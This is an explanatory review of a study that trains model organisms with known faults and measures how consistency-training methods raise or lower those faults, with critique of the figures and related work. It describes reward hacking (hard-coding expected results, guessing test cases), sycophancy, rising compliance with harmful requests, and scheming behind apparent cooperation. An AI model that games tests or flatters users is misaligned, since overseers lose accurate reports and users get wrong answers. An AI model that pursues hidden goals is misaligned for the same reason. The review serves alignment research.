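A model organism is a model that researchers fine-tune to show one known fault so they can study it. Africa and Mani made 108 of them. For each of four faults, they trained five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each, and two Llama models of 70 billion parameters once each.

| Fault | What the organism learned from | Test | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
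| Reward hacking | Low-stakes examples of gaming a test, such as writing the expected results into the code | 24 tasks that can be gamed | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions | 18% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance go with good ratings | Reviews that break the pattern | 40% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 cases of confirming a user's correct greatest common divisor | Users who give a wrong one | 78% |

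Emergent misalignment is general bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

Each organism was then trained with a consistency method. Five of the methods turn the organism's answers to new prompts (500 in the paper's worked example) into labels, then train the organism on them with ordinary fine-tuning.

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
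- Diverse decoding produces three answers with different decoding procedures and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured format, and keeps the plain answer only if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement writes a draft and then an improved version, which becomes the target.
- Self-rewarding writes one answer, has the model score it from 0 to 5, and trains on the answer with its score attached.

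The other two methods are BCT and ACT.

The size of the effect varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani used the share of runs in which the fault became less common as their main measure. They expected a share of about 50% for a method with no systematic effect. However, a run with no change lowers the share as much as a run in which the fault became more common, so a low share doesn't by itself prove that the fault usually got worse.

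### Which faults rose and which fell

Each cell shows the average change in the fault's rate, in percentage points, followed by the share of runs in which the rate fell. The figures are for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which the model trains on one answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
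|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 / 44% | 0.0 / 45% | +2.2 / 28% | +4.2 / 12% |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 / 80% | +0.2 / 38% | −3.9 / 61% | −1.7 / 42% |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 / 44% | −1.4 / 74% | +2.5 / 36% | +4.2 / 20% |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 / 80% | −5.3 / 76% | +0.1 / 48% | +7.8 / 24% |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 / 40% | −1.9 / 68% | −2.7 / 60% | +6.0 / 24% |
| ACT | −55.2 / 100% | −17.2 / 95% | +9.5 / 30% | +18.8 / 10% |
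| BCT | −48.5 / 95% | −17.5 / 95% | −13.2 / 70% | +10.0 / 35% |
| Plain self-training | −7.1 / 70% | −0.8 / 80% | +1.2 / 40% | −0.7 / 30% |

(The paper's main text gives different figures for some cells, such as 74% and −21.5 points for diverse decoding on reward hacking, because it adds two 70B runs to the 25 smaller ones. It also counts 602 runs in total, but the appendix tables add up to 682, since ACT and BCT had 80 runs each rather than 80 together.)

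Reward hacking fell on average with every method, while sycophancy rose with six of the seven. Across all methods and model sizes, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, compared with 63% for reward hacking and 72% for emergent misalignment. All three percentages differ significantly from 50%, but the test assumes that runs are independent, and up to seven of them start from the same organism. BCT's rise in sycophancy is less certain than ACT's, because sycophancy fell in 7 of BCT's 20 runs, which is compatible with chance, but in only 2 of ACT's. Spurious correlations showed no systematic effect.

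ACT and BCT have the largest effects in the table, but they also seem to have damaged the models. Accuracy on MMLU averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the label-generating methods and 25% for guessing. BCT averaged 1.5% on GPQA, so many of these models had probably stopped giving usable answers. A model in that state can't game a test successfully, so the near-perfect results on reward hacking are weak evidence that the training fixed the behaviour. The sycophancy results are also hard to interpret, because the judge had to label each reply as either agreeing with the user or correcting them, even if the reply made no sense.

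It is unclear how bad the damage was, because the same label-generation runs average about 33% on MMLU when grouped by model, which contradicts the 52% when grouped by method. One possible cause is that the versions of BCT and ACT described in the appendix take the clean target at every step from the model being trained instead of the starting model.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani first considered whether the methods select misaligned answers. Suppose a method draws k independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. According to their Proposition 3.2, if η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, both results are reversed.

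For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. Among three answers, the chance that at least one has a high score is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the chosen answer is sycophantic with probability

0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.575

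With many answers, the probability approaches 60%. If the two percentages were swapped, choosing among three answers would lower the probability to 42.5%. If both were 50%, choosing would make no difference.

When Africa and Mani estimated η from the organisms' answers, most of the curves were nearly flat. For diverse decoding on reward hacking in the 70B Instruct model, the misalignment rate stayed between 47% and 56% at every score level. Selection can't move the labels' misalignment rate outside that range, so it could hardly explain a drop of 28 points like the one in the smaller models. The clearest exception was reward hacking in the 8B Instruct model, where the highest-scoring answers were misaligned less often. The appendix links this curve to a rise in reward hacking at 70B, but according to the proposition, the curve predicts a fall. Reward hacking in the 8B Instruct model did fall,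 by 15 points on average.

They also varied k for three methods, using reward hacking in the 8B base model. With k = 1 there is only one option, so no selection takes place, yet reward hacking still fell by 15 to 22%, about as much as with any larger k. These results are noisy. The percentages appear to be relative to a starting rate of 22.8%, so a 22% drop would be only about 5 percentage points.

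Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably distribution shift, which they define as the KL divergence between the training targets and the model's own answers to the same prompts. But with k = 1, self-confidence trains on a sample of the model's own answers, so this divergence should be small, apart from the effect of a sampling temperature that favours likelier words. Something else, such as the choice of prompts or the limit of 256 tokens per answer, may explain why the fault faded.

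Changing the source of the labels had equally puzzling effects. Replacing half of them with labels from an 8B model without the fault doubled the reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5% to 39%, while labels from the stronger 70B Instruct model shrank it from 24.9% to 2.4%. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures both come from the same condition, with no labels replaced, so the difference between them gives an idea of the noise. The effects of replacement are considerably larger, which suggests that higher-quality labels aren't always more effective at removing a fault.

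### Plain self-training

The control in the last row of the table trains the model on the answer it produces when it always picks the most probable next token. This training reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs and did not raise sycophancy on average. Africa and Mani infer that training on the model's own answers is enough to weaken some faults, and that scoring or selecting answers strengthens sycophancy.

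The second inference is weakly supported. In direct comparisons on the same organisms, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control, by 7.2 points (p = 0.04, before correction for testing several methods). The two label-generating methods with the largest rises, self-refinement and self-rewarding, don't choose between answers. Diverse decoding, which does, was the only method that lowered sycophancy. Rewriting an answer or attaching a score may contribute to the rise, but the results don't suggest that selection itself does.

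Sycophancy also tended to rise when a separately trained reward model chose among an organism's answers, which is a common step in training commercial models. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem in preference training, where the models that generate the data can pass on their sycophancy through examples that look neutral.

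### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The rise in sycophancy depended strongly on the starting model. Averaged over the five label-generating methods, sycophancy rose 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only been pretrained, and fell 0.2 points in the Instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF (training on human ratings) protects against this effect, although Instruct models differ from base models in more than RLHF.

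These figures also imply that one model accounts for nearly all of the average rise. The label-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of about 4 points across the five smaller models. If the change was 19.8 points for the base Llama model and −0.2 for the Instruct version, the other three must have averaged a rise of less than one point. Two of those three, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be base models, so a lack of instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation.

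Instruction tuning does not prevent sycophancy in general either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training and found that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Yao and colleagues argue that the later stages mostly change how firmly a model holds its answer, and have much less effect on how much a user's claim sways it. An Instruct model may therefore have resisted further change because it was more confident in its arithmetic, but checking this would require measuring the model organisms' confidence.

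### Harmful compliance

Africa and Mani also tested the organisms on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores the harmfulness of responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. In one appendix passage, they treat higher scores as safer and call this an improvement, but in the main text they correctly describe it as a rise in harmful compliance.

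Useless answers and refusals both get low scores. Base models may therefore have scored near zero just after narrow fine-tuning because they could hardly answer. If so, part of the rise reflects recovered ability. The average score after training was 0.10 for base Llama 8B and 0.02 for the Instruct version.

Other work has found a much larger rise in models that started out safe. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) showed a teacher model a harmless extra remark, such as a word of praise, and trained a student to match the teacher without seeing the remark. The student then became the next teacher. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. At the worst point in training, compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests had risen from 31%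 to as much as 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B, while the models' mathematics and instruction-following held up. Training the same way on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect.

The result is a strong reason to keep the teacher fixed, as the original BCT does, and to test for harmful compliance even when every training response is safe.

### Stable and brittle faults

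Africa and Mani propose that consistency training reinforces stable faults and suppresses brittle ones, which would explain why the same methods strengthen some faults and weaken others. A stable fault persists when the prompt, format or random sampling changes, so the model's answers agree on it. A brittle fault appears in only some versions, so training for agreement can remove it. The idea resembles the expansion condition, under which a student keeps a teacher's mistake if the neighbouring examples share it.

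The direct evidence is a comparison of labels from the 8B and 70B Instruct models on the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' labels was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms, such as repeating a question to raise a count or guessing the test cases.

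This comparison shows that two models differ more on reward hacking than on sycophancy, but it does not measure stability, which is how consistently one model behaves when its prompt changes. The tasks may also account for part of the gap, because the sycophancy prompts are all about common divisors and invite similar answers, whereas the reward hacking tasks range from programming to choosing a grader. The label-generating methods did not raise average sycophancy in one of the two models, 8B Instruct, although sycophancy was supposed to be the stable fault.

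Another difficulty is that at 70B, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. That could be right, but without a separate measure of stability, the account could explain either a rise or a fall after the fact. The ten runs for each fault also come from two organisms, one per model, so they can't establish a trend with size.

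A fault's initial rate does not explain the pattern either. Reward hacking and sycophancy started at nearly the same rate, 76% and 78%, but moved in opposite directions. Something like stability may still matter. A proper test would measure how often each model organism repeats its fault across rewordings and repeated samples, then check whether this rate predicts the effect of training.

Independent evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is brittle. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to remove it almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. Once the lengths were matched, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Some of the suppression that Africa and Mani found could therefore come from a change in answer style.

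The paper also uses GPT-4o to judge emergent misalignment. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100, and answers that score below 30 count as misaligned. Moving this cut-off between 20 and 40 made little difference in 75 rescored runs, with misalignment falling in at least 96% of them. But in the main results, which use the cut-off of 30, misalignment fell in only 61% of the label-generation runs on models of similar size, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

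The stability account matters most for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing cooperative. The experiments did not test scheming, but Africa and Mani expect it to be coherent and goal-directed. If they are right that consistency training strengthens stable faults, it would make scheming worse.

### Why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy elsewhere

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made ordinary Gemma models less sycophantic, but the same methods made Africa and Mani's organisms more sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models respond to clean prompts. Ordinary models usually behave well on clean prompts, so training them to behave the same way on both prompts spreads good behaviour. The organisms were already sycophantic, so their responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

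Matching a model's behaviour on wrapped prompts to its behaviour on clean ones should make it worse if it behaves worse on the clean prompts. If a model behaves badly on 5% of clean prompts and 50% of wrapped ones, matching should bring the 50% down, but if the figures are 80% and 60%, it should push the 60% up. Irpan and colleagues guarded against such a rise by filtering their jailbreak data, and Gautam and Shah did so by taking their targets from a setting in which the model behaved well.

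Whether this happened to the organisms is less clear. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while in the wrapped prompt a user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. The clean prompt contains no claim to agree with, so the response to it can be wrong but not sycophantic. Damage from training, or a target that moved with the model, could also have raised the sycophancy score. Comparing accuracy on the clean questions before and after training would help separate these explanations.

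The emergent misalignment results fit the explanation better. Those model organisms had learned to give bad advice from prompts in which the user offered to take large risks, so their advice was probably safer when the prompt lacked that offer. BCT and ACT then moved the responses to wrapped prompts towards these safer ones, and misalignment fell.

Later papers have accepted the warning without repeating the experiment. Pres and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in model organisms. Gupta and colleagues came closest to a follow-up when they compared four consistency methods on ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama. All four methods made the models less likely to follow the kind of wrong user suggestion used in training, as the explanation predicts for models that start out well-behaved.

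BCT made Llama more likely to follow a suggestion placed at the very end of the prompt, whereas the training prompts put the suggestion before the question. Plain self-training, the control that looked harmless in the organisms, also made Llama more likely to follow suggestions, though on Gemma it gave two thirds of BCT's improvement on the kind of suggestion used in training.

Training also made the models less likely to follow users who were right. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a suggestion, either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones. Each method's loss is lowest when the model ignores the suggestion altogether, so training discourages following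 correct suggestions too. Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the true answers to correct BCT's targets whenever the user was right. The resulting models followed correct suggestions more often than those trained with ordinary BCT, but they also followed wrong ones more often.
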